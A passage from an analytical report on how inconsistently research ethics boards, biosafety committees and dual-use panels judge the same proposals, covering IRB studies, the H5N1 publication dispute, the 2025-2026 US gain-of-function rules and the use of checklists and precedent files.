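More hazardous studies did not always wait longer for approval. Green and colleagues only observed how the centres treated common diseases, yet their typical wait was more than seven times as long as that of the asthma researchers, who were testing a treatment. Boards also caused only part of the delay. In the asthma trial, investigators took a median of 58 days to submit their applications after receiving the protocol, longer than the boards took to approve them. Investigators presumably spent some of that time on the boards' paperwork, but the survey did not separate this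 from other causes.

*The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* reports that review of an observational study at nine sites cost $56,191, or 16.8% of the grant, and that the sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages. Staff at the coordinating centre spent long periods translating and passing on messages between boards and local investigators. Ferguson and Master cite a larger study whose researchers sent 105,888 pages to 125 boards, about 850 pages each, and spent more than $10,000 on paper, copying and postage alone.

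Making participants safer might have justified the extra reviews, but some made matters worse. In another study that Ferguson and Master describe, boards at 25 sites made a median of 46.5 changes to the consent form. The changes introduced errors into two-thirds of the forms and made them longer and harder to read. One board in yet another study wanted copies of the consent forms kept in an office of the participants' employer, where managers might have learned who had taken part. A board can thus create a hazard while trying to control one, and measuring its diligence by the number of changes it requests would count harmful changes in its favor.

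### Who reports the disagreements

*Differences between research ethics committees* (Edwards et al., 2007) reviewed 26 reports of such differences, most of them by researchers describing their own applications. Several of the studies above are also of this kind, which affects how far anyone can generalise from them.

Researchers are more likely to write about a review that went badly. In a hypothetical set of 100 multisite studies, 90 have a smooth review and ten a chaotic one. If five of the ten groups with a chaotic review publish an account and only one of the other 90 does, five of the six published cases will be chaotic, even though 90% of the reviews went well. The published cases are therefore enough to prove that boards sometimes differ wildly, but not to estimate how often.

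Applicants also have an interest in the outcome. In their account of the nine-site study, the researchers concluded that the reviews had no discernible effect on protecting participants, since the essential procedures never changed substantially and no participant suffered an adverse incident. But a minimal-risk study would probably have harmed nobody under any system of review, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence. The researchers also decided themselves which procedures were essential, and a board member might have disagreed.

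The published cases also leave out studies that never started. A group that abandons a project after two refusals has no multisite study to write about, which may help explain why so many of the published cases end in approval at every site.

The bias affects some findings more than others. An annoyed researcher can still count days correctly, and anyone can check whether a consent form mentions the risks. A researcher's judgement that a change was trivial or a delay pointless deserves more suspicion. The literature has grown since 2007, and *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 61 papers that examined variation between boards, 31% of those it analysed. But applicants see only what the board writes down, so if a hazard is missing from their file, they can't tell whether members discussed and dismissed it or never mentioned it.

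### What boards discuss in their meetings

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, avoided this problem by observing the meetings. Between November 2006 and July 2009, they recorded boards reviewing 104 protocols in 20 meetings at ten leading academic medical centres. They wanted to know whether the boards covered seven criteria in the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human participants.

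The team first read each application and noted which relevant criteria it did not adequately address. The team then searched the meeting transcript to see whether the board had discussed each one. The last column below shows the number of undiscussed gaps divided by all 104 reviews.

| Criterion | Applications with a gap | Gaps the board did not discuss | Undiscussed gaps as a share of all reviews |
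|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) | 50% |
| Monitoring data to ensure safety | 59 | 32 (54%) | 31% |
| Selecting participants fairly | 52 | 31 (60%) | 30% |
| Minimising risks | 82 | 17 (21%) | 16% |
| Protecting privacy | 52 | 13 (25%) | 13% |
| Protecting vulnerable participants | 55 | 7 (13%) | 7% |

Consent received far more attention. Boards discussed it in 102 of the 104 reviews (98%) and asked questions or requested changes in 92. The 98% is not directly comparable with the percentages in the third column, because Lidz and colleagues counted consent across all reviews but counted the other criteria only where the application had left a gap. The last column, which allows a fairer comparison, shows that in half of all reviews neither the application nor the board dealt adequately with the balance of risks and benefits. The equivalent figure for consent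 is at most 2%.

In an interview for Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz said that boards often take the benefit of a study for granted. He would have liked them to ask whether the study would teach anyone anything, but he called this "a really hard question for an IRB to tackle successfully". He also described applications that excluded all vulnerable people without explaining why, and boards that did not ask for a reason. Such an exclusion can keep a group out of research that might help it, even though it looks protective.

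A board that did not discuss a criterion in its meeting may still have considered it, because members read applications in advance and staff settle some points beforehand. Lidz replied that the committee itself needs to assess these criteria. Boards discussed minimising risk in 65 of the 82 cases with a gap, but in two of those 65 they never resolved the issue. Lidz thought the discussions were thoughtful and serious but incomplete, and suggested that the chair keep a checklist. His team did not set out to compare the ten centres, so the totals do not show whether a few boards were responsible for most of the gaps. All ten were prominent institutions that had agreed to be recorded, and ordinary boards may well cover less.

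The focus on consent matches the records of multisite studies. Most boards in the asthma trial changed the consent form, and the German and Austrian boards asked mainly for better grammar, wording and readability. This is probably because any member can improve a sentence in a finished form, while weighing risks against benefits requires members to predict what the study will do and what people will learn from it. Reviewers of the flaw-finding test could likewise easily spend an hour rewording the promise to notify software maintainers and no time on how much the steering software would help an attacker.

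### Past cases as a source of disagreement

Laura Stark of Vanderbilt University found in her research on IRBs that board members compared a protocol with cases they had already decided, and rarely applied broad rules such as the Common Rule to it. She used this finding to help explain why IRBs disagree, at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*. Survey researchers had tended to blame uneven resources, and expected boards with more staff, time and training to reach more consistent decisions, but Stark thought this was only part of the answer.

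She calls these cases local precedents. Because boards have different histories, two of them can conscientiously apply the same regulation to the same study and reach different conclusions. Suppose two boards that review AI research both receive the flaw-finding test. One remembers a student whose scanning program crashed a hospital's server, and the other remembers a security test that helped a company repair its product. The first board will probably ask about live systems and the second about prompt disclosure, even if both have the same written policy.

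This would produce pattern noise. Stark's remarks about membership also suggest a link with occasion noise. Boards with high turnover lose their memory of past cases and are likely to treat similar protocols differently from one year to the next. But when members stay for years, boards become set in their decisions and notice a narrower range of problems.

Stark accepted the use of precedent but saw trouble when a board applies a habit formed at one site to a study of many sites, or compares a new research method with an old one that it only superficially resembles. The second problem is worst in a young field, where a board has few relevant cases and must borrow from elsewhere. She doubted that institutions could remove discretion from review and preferred to manage it. She suggested sharing files of past decisions, giving one board responsibility for a whole network of studies, and assigning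 reviewers from the applicant's research tradition, from other institutions if necessary to keep personal politics out.

Interviews with board members partly support her account. For *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members at 34 institutions. Differences between boards seemed to him to reflect an institution's history and culture, or the personality of a chair or an outspoken member, more than the local community's values. Interviewees often defended local review by saying that communities have different values, but none gave a clear example.

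Local knowledge helped one board review a study of parenting skills that aimed to help young mothers with little family support. The protocol met almost all the requirements on paper, but members knew that the chosen hospital accepted only private patients, so the study would miss the poorer women who stood to gain most. The board could not insist on another hospital, but it urged the researchers to advertise in clinics that these women used. A distant board could have learned about the hospital's policy, but only if it had thought to ask.

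### One board for every site

The United States has responded by removing the extra boards. WCG, a company that sells IRB reviews, explains in *FDA's Proposed Rule for Single IRB Review in Cooperative Research* that the Common Rule now requires a single IRB for research that several American institutions carry out together. The FDA has its own regulations for the trials it oversees, including trials of new drugs, and in September 2022 it proposed a matching requirement in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*. Public comment closed that November, according to WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes*.

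The FDA's requirement was still unfinished in the summer of 2026. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reported on 24 June that requiring a single board for industry trials would need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. The requirement is part of Operation TrialBlazer, a government programme to speed up clinical trials. Most of the programme's announcements were proposals, non-binding drafts, requests for information and voluntary pilots, according to *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. In August, a table from the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that supports the FDA's work, listed a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions and guidance documents. That entry is weak evidence that the agency had completed the rule within two months of BioCentury's report.

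Pearl O'Rourke of Partners HealthCare and Harvard Medical School described to the same workshop as Stark how a single board works in practice. Her institution reviewed studies for NeuroNEXT, a network of about 25 medical centres that tests treatments for rare neurological diseases. A protocol went through these steps:

1. The researchers submitted it through the network's coordinating centre.
2. Two IRB chairs checked that it was ready for review.
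3. The hospitals chosen for the study read it and sent the central board any substantive or local concerns, which the researchers might then have to resolve.
4. The full central board reviewed it.
5. Each hospital decided whether to go ahead with the approved protocol or drop out.

The third step lets the central board learn of facts such as the private hospital's admissions policy. But each hospital still had to run its own reviews of matters such as biosafety, radiation and conflicts of interest, and to supervise the research on its premises. The 25 centres needed 57 agreements to rely on the central board, because many had affiliates. Even after signing, some people insisted that the first protocol needed their own IRB's approval. O'Rourke thought that a single board could improve efficiency and perhaps quality, but she said that requiring one for all multisite research would be "unconscionable",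 given how little the government had said about the work and money involved.

Central review seems to save time. Ferguson and Master describe a trial network in Australia in which the other ethics committees agreed to accept one lead committee's review. Approval time fell by 27%, although each site still had to complete a separate legal review that could delay the start. In the United States, Klitzman cites a study that found central boards saved time, staff effort and money, but it did not assess the quality of the reviews.

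The ventilation trial shows why quality needs to be tested separately from consistency. Suppose its organisers had picked one of the 16 boards at random and used it for all 16 hospitals. Every patient would have received the same form, but 13 of the 16 boards had approved an incomplete form, so there would have been an 81% chance that every hospital used one. Over many such draws, the average number of hospitals with an incomplete form would still be 13, although each draw would affect either all 16 hospitals or none.

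The same holds for estimates of risk. In the earlier example, three boards estimated a true risk of 10% at 4%, 10% and 16%, giving an average squared error of 24. If one of them is chosen at random to be the only board, the expected squared error is still 24, because that board has a one in three chance of being exactly right and a two in three chance of being six points out. Averaging the three estimates gives the correct figure of 10%. Independent judgements reduce error when someone combines them. The old multisite system rarely combined them, since each board's view applied only to its own hospital, and the single-board system does not collect them at all.

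Removing the extra boards may also make a hidden hazard less likely to be noticed. If each of four boards independently has a 30% chance of noticing it, there is a 76% chance that at least one will, compared with 30% for a single board. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because boards that follow the same rules tend to overlook the same things, and because a board that notices a hazard protects patients elsewhere only if the researchers change the study everywhere. Still, Ferguson and Master accept that repeated review may sometimes bring closer scrutiny, and warn against treating every inconsistency as a fall in quality.

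A central board could make up for this by being better than the boards it replaces. It can recruit specialists, it builds up one set of precedents, and it sees the adverse events from every site, while a local board sees only its own. But its quality depends on its members, and Klitzman's interviewees thought that central boards varied widely in quality for this reason. Some central boards are commercial, and Stark pointed out that the sponsors who hire them want research to move quickly. The board that approved the GAO's fictitious device was also private, and under a single-board system no second board would have seen the protocol.

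## Biosafety committees and dual-use research

No published study appears to have given the same protocol to several institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) and compared their verdicts, although researchers have done this with ethics boards and animal care committees. The strongest evidence on how reviewers judge hazardous biology comes from individuals who rated the same projects alone, so conclusions about committees can only be inferred from it.

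A better test of whether institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) make consistent decisions has been possible for years. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020) describes gene-transfer trials, many of them in cancer, that ran at several hospitals in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. A single institutional review board could review such a trial for every hospital, but three or more IBCs also reviewed it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of their decisions. Sixteen institutions drew up an agreement under which one IBC can review a project for the others. It covers only the Boston area because an IBC's outside members must represent the surrounding community. Caruso and colleagues point out that no published evidence showed the repeated reviews made anyone safer. There was also no published evidence that they were useless, and each project that now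 goes to a single committee removes a chance to find out whether repeated review helps.

### Eighteen experts and four projects

For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) worked with iGEM, an international competition in which student teams spend a summer on synthetic biology projects, engineering organisms with new functions. Between July and November 2021, they recruited 18 experienced reviewers of biological risk and 49 recent competitors. A separate group of experts had helped them choose four past projects that raised enough concern to deserve a review. The paper calls the projects "insect vectors", "immune escape", "psilocybin" (the hallucinogen in some mushrooms) and "non-canonical amino acids" (building blocks that natural proteins do not normally contain). None involved an agent or type of experiment on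 the US government's lists, so the rules did not require a formal dual-use review.

Participants worked alone and could review up to four projects. For each one, they went through these steps:

1. They read a packet of four to eight pages, condensed from the safety form that the student team had filled in. It left out the team's name and iGEM's own assessment.
2. The students, but not the experts, gave a first rating of the project's risk.
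3. Everyone answered questions about the nature, size and likelihood of possible harms and benefits, adapted from the NIH's 2014 guide to dual-use research of concern (DURC).
4. They rated the project's overall risk and overall benefit from 1 to 5.
5. They considered eight measures, which included more training, better biosafety, tighter control of communications, and changing or stopping the project. An answer of "seriously consider" or stronger counted as an endorsement.

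Eight to eleven experts and 27 to 30 students assessed each project. On two projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The average ratings of three of the four projects were statistically indistinguishable, so a project's score depended heavily on who rated it.

The scale ran from "very low" to "very high", so the experts' ratings may have differed partly because they understood those words differently. The same may be true of the IRBs that rated one genetic study anywhere from minimal to high risk. But the experts' answers also varied widely when they were asked for a number. Greene and colleagues showed them the official definition of DURC and asked what percentage of current synthetic biology research had the potential to meet it. The answers ranged from 3% to 100%, with an average of 46%. Greene and colleagues believe that the large majority of projects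 have little or no such potential.

The measures would affect a research team more than the ratings, because the team would have to carry them out. Two randomly chosen experts who had reviewed the same project agreed on about 60% of the eight measures. This figure needs the same correction for chance as agreement between boards. Experts endorsed an average of 2.43 measures per project, or 30% of the eight. Two people endorsing measures at random at that rate would agree on 58% of them (0.30² + 0.70²), so kappa is about 0.05, barely above chance. Agreement was higher, at 81%, on whether to change or stop a project, mainly because few experts wanted to do either. It was 53% on the other six measures.

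People who saw more risk also tended to ask for more measures. The correlation was 0.49, so the risk ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in how many measures people endorsed. Two reviewers could therefore agree on the size of a risk and still give the team different instructions.

Greene and colleagues expected the experts to vary less than the students because they shared more knowledge. They found no sign of this, although eight to eleven experts per project are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The experts were also no more confident in their ratings than the students were. On average, experts rated the projects about 0.6 points less risky, mostly because of the psilocybin project, which experts rated 1.8 and students 3.5. The students may have counted producing an illegal drug as misuse, while the experts may have thought it outside the definition of dual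 use. If so, a sentence in the instructions clarifying this could have removed much of the gap.

The students' average rating after answering the form's questions was statistically indistinguishable from their average before, both overall and on each project. Individual students may still have changed their ratings in opposite directions, leaving the average the same. The experts gave only one rating, so the effect of the questions on experienced reviewers is unknown. The study also had no comparison group that worked without the questions, unlike some trials of checklists in other fields.

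### What a panel of five can miss

Dual-use reviewers usually meet as a group, and US policy requires at least five members. Greene and colleagues therefore asked how often a five-member group would, by chance, leave out a view that a substantial minority of experts hold.

Two of the eight experts who answered the question would have stopped the insect project. If a quarter of all suitable experts share their view, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 23.7% chance (0.75⁵) of including nobody who does. Only one of the eight would have stopped the psilocybin project, and the same calculation gives a 51.3% chance (0.875⁵) that a panel includes nobody with that view. The last two rows of the table extend this calculation.

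| | Insect vectors | Psilocybin |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who would stop the project | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Panels of five with no such member | 23.7% | 51.3% |
| Pairs of panels in which only one has such a member | 36% | 50% |
| Panels in which such members are a majority | 10% | 2% |

If the members voted without discussion, about one panel in ten would stop the insect project, and two panels would reach the same verdict 81% of the time. But in 36% of pairs, only one of the two panels would include a member who wanted to stop it.

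These percentages are imprecise because they come from a sample of only eight experts. Two of the eight objected, so the true share of experts who would stop the insect project could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. The chance of a panel without an objector would be 85% at the low end of that range and less than 1% at the high end. The calculation is also based on random selection, but institutions do not choose members at random. A university that recruits five colleagues from one department will probably miss minority views more often than the calculation implies, and one that mixes disciplines or uses a larger panel will probably miss them less often.

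A panel that lacks an objector is also not necessarily mistaken, because the objector might have been wrong. Greene and colleagues had no independent measure of the projects' risk. They argue only that a view held by more than a tenth of experts plausibly deserves a hearing when a mistake could cause serious harm. They add that discussion tends to harden the opinions of a like-minded panel. They think this fits anecdotal reports that institutions' dual-use panels approve nearly everything, but the panels could also be doing so because the projects they review pose little danger.

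Greene and colleagues give several reasons to expect less variation from real committees. Committee members can pool what they know, for instance about how often projects fail or what malicious groups can do. The four projects were also borderline cases, because the pilot had selected projects that raised concern and iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous work. The reviewers could not question the research teams, and several complained that they lacked the information to judge. But reducing four possible answers on each measure to two may have hidden some disagreement. Nobody has measured how much of the variation discussion would remove.

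Any remaining inconsistency between biosafety committees would matter more than a difference between two IRBs over a consent form. An escaped organism or a published recipe can harm people far from the institution that approved the work, so local values are a weak reason for local standards. Greene and colleagues argue that if institutions tolerate different amounts of risk, they cannot all match what the public would accept. They concede that the idea of a single public risk tolerance may sound incoherent, but reply that governments already impose one whenever they set safety requirements for cars. They suggest borrowing from nuclear regulation, where the US regulator adopts a level of risk so low that nearly everyone would accept it and requires the measures needed to stay below it. That would settle how much risk to allow, but reviewers would still have to estimate the risk, which Greene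 and colleagues admit is far harder for misuse than for a reactor accident.

### The H5N1 papers

A dispute over two papers on bird flu shows what can happen when reviewers are senior, meet in person and can obtain more information. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, submitted papers on forms of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work, and the government announced this advice in December.

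In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together a group in Geneva that included many influenza specialists. The group concluded that both papers should be published in full after a delay. The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and this time it supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

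The case had changed somewhat between the board's two decisions, so the reversal isn't a clean example of occasion noise. The authors had clarified their papers, and the board heard new evidence that the findings could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the details only to people who needed them, so the middle course the board had first recommended was no longer available. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome. If he was right, the second decision was less independent than it appears from the vote.

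The difference between the NSABB's first advice and the Geneva group's looks more like pattern noise. The NSABB, which was set up to consider misuse, wanted to withhold the details, while the Geneva group, which included many influenza specialists, wanted to share them. Each had good reason for its focus. The choice of committee may therefore have mattered as much as the content of the papers.

A smaller committee could also have given the opposite advice on the same evidence. If officials had drawn five members at random from the 18 who voted on Fouchier's paper, there would have been an 18% chance that a majority opposed publication.

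No one is known to have misused either paper, but this does not settle who was right. If publication carried a one in a thousand chance of disaster, no disaster would follow 999 times out of 1,000. The board also reviewed the case only after the experiments were over.

### Committees that did not meet

Most IBCs work almost unnoticed, unlike the NSABB, whose decisions received worldwide attention. In 2004, the activist Edward Hammond asked 390 IBCs for their minutes, which the NIH requires them to give to any member of the public. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that many universities declined and that some did not seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

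Hammond was a campaigner, and a committee's refusal to hand over minutes does not prove that it reviews badly. But surveys of hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010 found failures unrelated to secrecy. Many committees did not train their members, and many approved research through expedited reviews without the full committee, both of which broke NIH requirements. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. Comparing verdicts would not reveal this last failure, because experiments that are never submitted do not receive one.

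In about 2007, the NIH concluded that Virginia Tech's IBC was not functioning properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who later chaired the committee, told Undark that researchers there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". Chairing it was gruelling. Protocols ran to 50 or 100 pages, and when nobody at the university knew a particular pathogen, he had to find a reviewer elsewhere. He also sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work was not safe enough, while his own bid for tenure depended on senior colleagues. The experience convinced Adelman that IBCs can be effective if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university.

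In October 2021, a reporter for Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes of their biosafety committee meetings. None supplied any within six weeks. Four eventually sent minutes and invited the reporter to meetings, and a fifth had its minutes ready after almost five months. The reporter observed three meetings, all of them lively. At New York Medical College, members debated whether a study needed the lowest of the four biosafety levels or the next one up. At Columbia University, a community member questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study two coronaviruses had done enough to keep them apart. These committees scrutinized the protocols, but committees that admit a journalist are probably among the better ones.

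Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency does not audit IBCs because this is not its role as a funder. It works with institutions on problems as they come up. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of the system, sees a built-in conflict of interest in letting an institution judge its own research. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, replies that institutions have every reason to avoid the trouble that a weak committee brings, and that weak programmes are rare in her experience, though without audits neither she nor Ebright can cite a count of them.

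In Boston, work in laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels needs approval from an independent city committee as well as from the institution. Boston University's head of research compliance told Undark that the local rules slow research down and do not necessarily make anyone safer. The university has a stake in that view because it is an applicant. Someone could use the city's files to help test the claim by comparing what the city committee demanded with what the institution's committee had already required.

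ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety professionals, asked the NIH in March 2026 for authority and funding comparable to those of IRBs and animal care committees. In its survey of members, one respondent described "*wildly* different interpretations of laboratory safety" across states and types of institution, even where laboratories might be working with the same agents. Another wrote that people now treat an agent's risk group, which describes the organism, as if it were the biosafety level, which describes the precautions. These remarks are anonymous, so they show only what some practitioners believe, but the second suggests how two committees could agree about an organism and still require different precautions for it.

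Several respondents wanted tools that would leave less to local judgement. One proposed an online form where researchers would enter an agent's properties and receive a compulsory minimum biosafety level, so that scientists and managers could no longer negotiate over the minimum. Such a form would make minimums consistent across committees, but any errors in it would affect every committee. Those errors would be most likely for new organisms that the form's designers had not foreseen.

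### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for what the administration calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes biological agents more dangerous. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the agency's May and June 2025 notices that carried out the order. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

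The US government's July 2026 policy separates research it will not fund from research it may fund after review. The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. Work that "could potentially" produce one of those outcomes, with similar consequences, may go ahead only after a federal review body has confirmed that the ban does not cover it. A project's eligibility for funding can therefore depend on whether reviewers judge a risk to be substantial or only possible.

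People whose ratings of the same project span four points of a five-point scale are unlikely to draw that line in the same place. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". That test depends on experts broadly agreeing, and Greene and colleagues did not find such agreement. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control of such research, said in the Chinese account that the policy could prove too lenient or too strict in practice.

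The government chose this flexibility deliberately. Earlier policy relied heavily on lists of agents and experiments, which the new policy replaces with an assessment of risk. Lists are good for reliability, because two reviewers will usually agree on whether a pathogen is listed, but they are worse for validity, because a dangerous project may involve nothing on the list. All four iGEM projects fell outside the old lists, yet two experts thought that one of the projects should stop. The new policy can catch such projects, but only if the people applying it recognise them.

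Researchers must first state in writing whether their proposal meets either definition. If they say it does, the project goes to review. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work may lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Flagging a harmless project only adds time and paperwork, so many researchers will probably flag anything doubtful or avoid the subject. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down such broadly defined categories will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

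The policy also provides for checks on consistency, which the old IBC system largely lacked, but it makes them optional. The federal review body may randomly audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work is not of concern. The White House science office and other agencies may also review a sample of studies to see whether funders apply the policy in the same way.

Suppose researchers file 400 such statements in a year and four of them are wrong. A random audit of 100 would include one of the four on average, with about a 32% chance of including none. But it would give two independent judgements on each of 100 projects, which is more than anyone has published about IBCs. The audit would be most useful if the auditors reported how often they disagreed with the researchers and why. It would not show how much work scientists had dropped to avoid the question.

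The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the federal review body and until 17 November to issue guidance on review standards. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review entities. Potentially dangerous work remains suspended until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

Rules for ordinary biosafety are changing separately. Since June 2025, the NIH has required institutions to post their IBCs' minutes online, so a researcher repeating Hammond's survey would no longer need to write 390 letters. The agency's draft policy of August 2026 would replace its existing guidelines, and comments closed on 19 October. A table from NIH (2026) sets out the main differences:

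| | Current guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Review by one member or a small group | Not allowed | Allowed for listed types of lower-risk research |
| Lowering the containment for a project | Needs NIH approval | IBC can approve it for moderate-risk agents; NIH decides first requests for the most dangerous |
| Incident reports | Available on request under freedom-of-information law | Institution must post them on a public website |
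| Format of minutes | No required template | Compulsory template |

The first change would legalise, for some research, a practice recorded as a violation in the surveys of 2002 to 2010. It could give the full committee more time for difficult protocols. It would also leave some decisions to one person, with nobody else to notice an error, so the list needs to be limited to types of research on which reviewers already agree. The draft's examples include work with well-characterised cell lines. Reviewers seem likely to agree about that work, but nobody has tested whether they do.

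NIH says the compulsory templates are meant to ensure consistency and good information. Templates can make records consistent without making judgements consistent, since two committees can fill in the same form and reach opposite conclusions. But records in one format would at least let researchers compare how committees treat similar experiments, which was almost impossible with the patchy minutes of the past.

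These rules would do little to control hazardous biological research done only on a computer. The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Researchers could therefore build a model that designs such agents without breaking the ban, and the policy's restrictions would apply once a proposal included plans to make a dangerous one. Until then, the policy provides only for the White House science office to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

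## What checklists and structured forms have achieved

When two boards treat the same proposal differently, one may have overlooked something, or both may have noticed the same things and applied different standards. Organisations often respond to either problem with a "checklist", a word people use for several tools. A plain list reminds reviewers of points to cover. A structured form requires them to score parts of a judgement separately, such as how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. A file of past decisions shows them how a board resolved similar cases.

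| Tool | Effect on missed items | Effect on differing standards |
|---|---|---|
| List of points to cover | Can prevent them, if the point is on the list | Little |
| Form with separate scores | Can prevent them, if the form has a line for the point | Can locate the difference, and narrow it if the form defines each score |
| File of past decisions | Can prevent them, if an earlier case raised the point | Can narrow the difference, if reviewers accept earlier decisions as a guide |

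In the flaw-finding test, a list with the entry "software to be released" would have drawn every board's attention to the steering software, but the boards would still have had to decide whether the group should publish it. All 12 WHEAT committees noticed the issue of opt-out consent and still disagreed about it, so a list could not have settled their dispute.

### Lists and templates on research boards

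IRBs use checklists widely and for different purposes. *IRB Reviewer Summary & Checklist for eProtocol Submissions* (Liwag, 2025) begins with boxes for training certificates, conflict-of-interest forms, consent documents and survey instruments, all of which anyone can verify by opening the file. A tick in a later box, for whether the research design is "sufficient for review", records the reviewer's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

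The checklist in the University of Utah IRB's *Board Member Guidance Series* (2025) follows the federal criteria for approval, including whether the researchers have minimised risks and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits. Reviewers have to address the criteria in writing and again when they present the study to the board. This is a sensible response to Lidz and colleagues' finding that half of the reviews they recorded did not deal adequately with the balance of risks and benefits. How much it helps depends on why boards skip the question. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* suggests that members may not know the standards well enough, which a checklist would fix. Lidz thought the question was very hard, in which case reviewers with a checklist may write something about risks and benefits without judging them any better.

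No published study appears to have measured how much IRBs agreed before and after adopting a checklist. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* included 198 empirical articles on ethics review and noted that the field had no agreed criteria for assessing it. According to a webinar summary from HHS, the US health department, the GAO recommended in 2023 that officials and interested groups examine ways to measure how well IRBs protect people. Its suggestions included mock protocols, a kind of planted test case. Sending the same mock protocol to boards with and without a checklist would test whether checklists make boards' decisions more consistent.

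The closest evidence comes from England, where the Health Research Authority gives its committees a template for minutes covering ten areas, such as recruitment, informed consent and the balance of risks and benefits. Trace and Kolstoe found that all 20 committees in the sleep-box exercise used the template but seldom put their comments under the most appropriate headings. It was not uncommon for minutes to state that an area had raised no issues and then list issues from that area among the reasons for the decision. This may be because chairs took up concerns as members raised them, and the minute-taker had to sort them afterwards. Some minute-takers dislike the template and would rather record the meeting as it happens.

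The template gave the minutes a more uniform structure, but committees with similar minutes still reached different opinions. Since every committee used the template, the exercise can't show whether they would have differed more without it. A template for minutes also shapes the record of a discussion after it has taken place.

Trace and Kolstoe add that because such guidance has generally succeeded, some people argue that ethics committees should aim only to apply written codes consistently and leave more abstract questions alone. Trace and Kolstoe disagree, because new kinds of research keep raising problems the codes do not yet cover.

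### Files of past decisions

Stark found that board members already reason from cases they remember. A written record of those cases would let them check their memories, and it would still be available after members left. *Managing What You Can't Measure* says that IRBs have little access to their own earlier decisions and none to the reasoning of other boards. If staff labelled each protocol by intervention, condition and level of risk, software could show a board the most similar studies it had reviewed. The board could still decide differently if the facts or a new ethical argument justified it.

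*Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* (Bean, Henry and colleagues, 2010) describes a "decision bank" built by Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, a Canadian hospital. It sorts the ethics board's rulings by issue, such as consent, study design or privacy. The hospital had only just begun to use it at the time, and no one seems to have measured its effect on consistency since.

American researchers later tried to work out what a good entry in such a file would look like. *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* (Seykora, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot to develop a comprehensive, valid, searchable and efficient tool for summarising decisions. The consortium behind the pilot, AEREO, started with comparative effectiveness research, which compares treatments already in use, and tried several methods of summarising decisions that boards had already made. AEREO's co-chair Holly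 Fernandez Lynch explains in Relias Media's *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* that none of the methods met all four criteria. The team concluded that someone has to write the summary while the board is reviewing the protocol.

Incomplete records probably caused much of the difficulty, because IRBs rarely document their decisions as fully as judges do in published opinions. Anyone summarising an old decision therefore has to reconstruct the reasons from whatever survives, which is slow and may credit the board with reasons it never had. The criteria also conflict, since a fuller summary takes longer to write. In autumn 2026, AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026) still listed the precedent system as in progress, with research under way on what would help or hinder institutions in using it. It is unknown whether boards with such a system agree more often.

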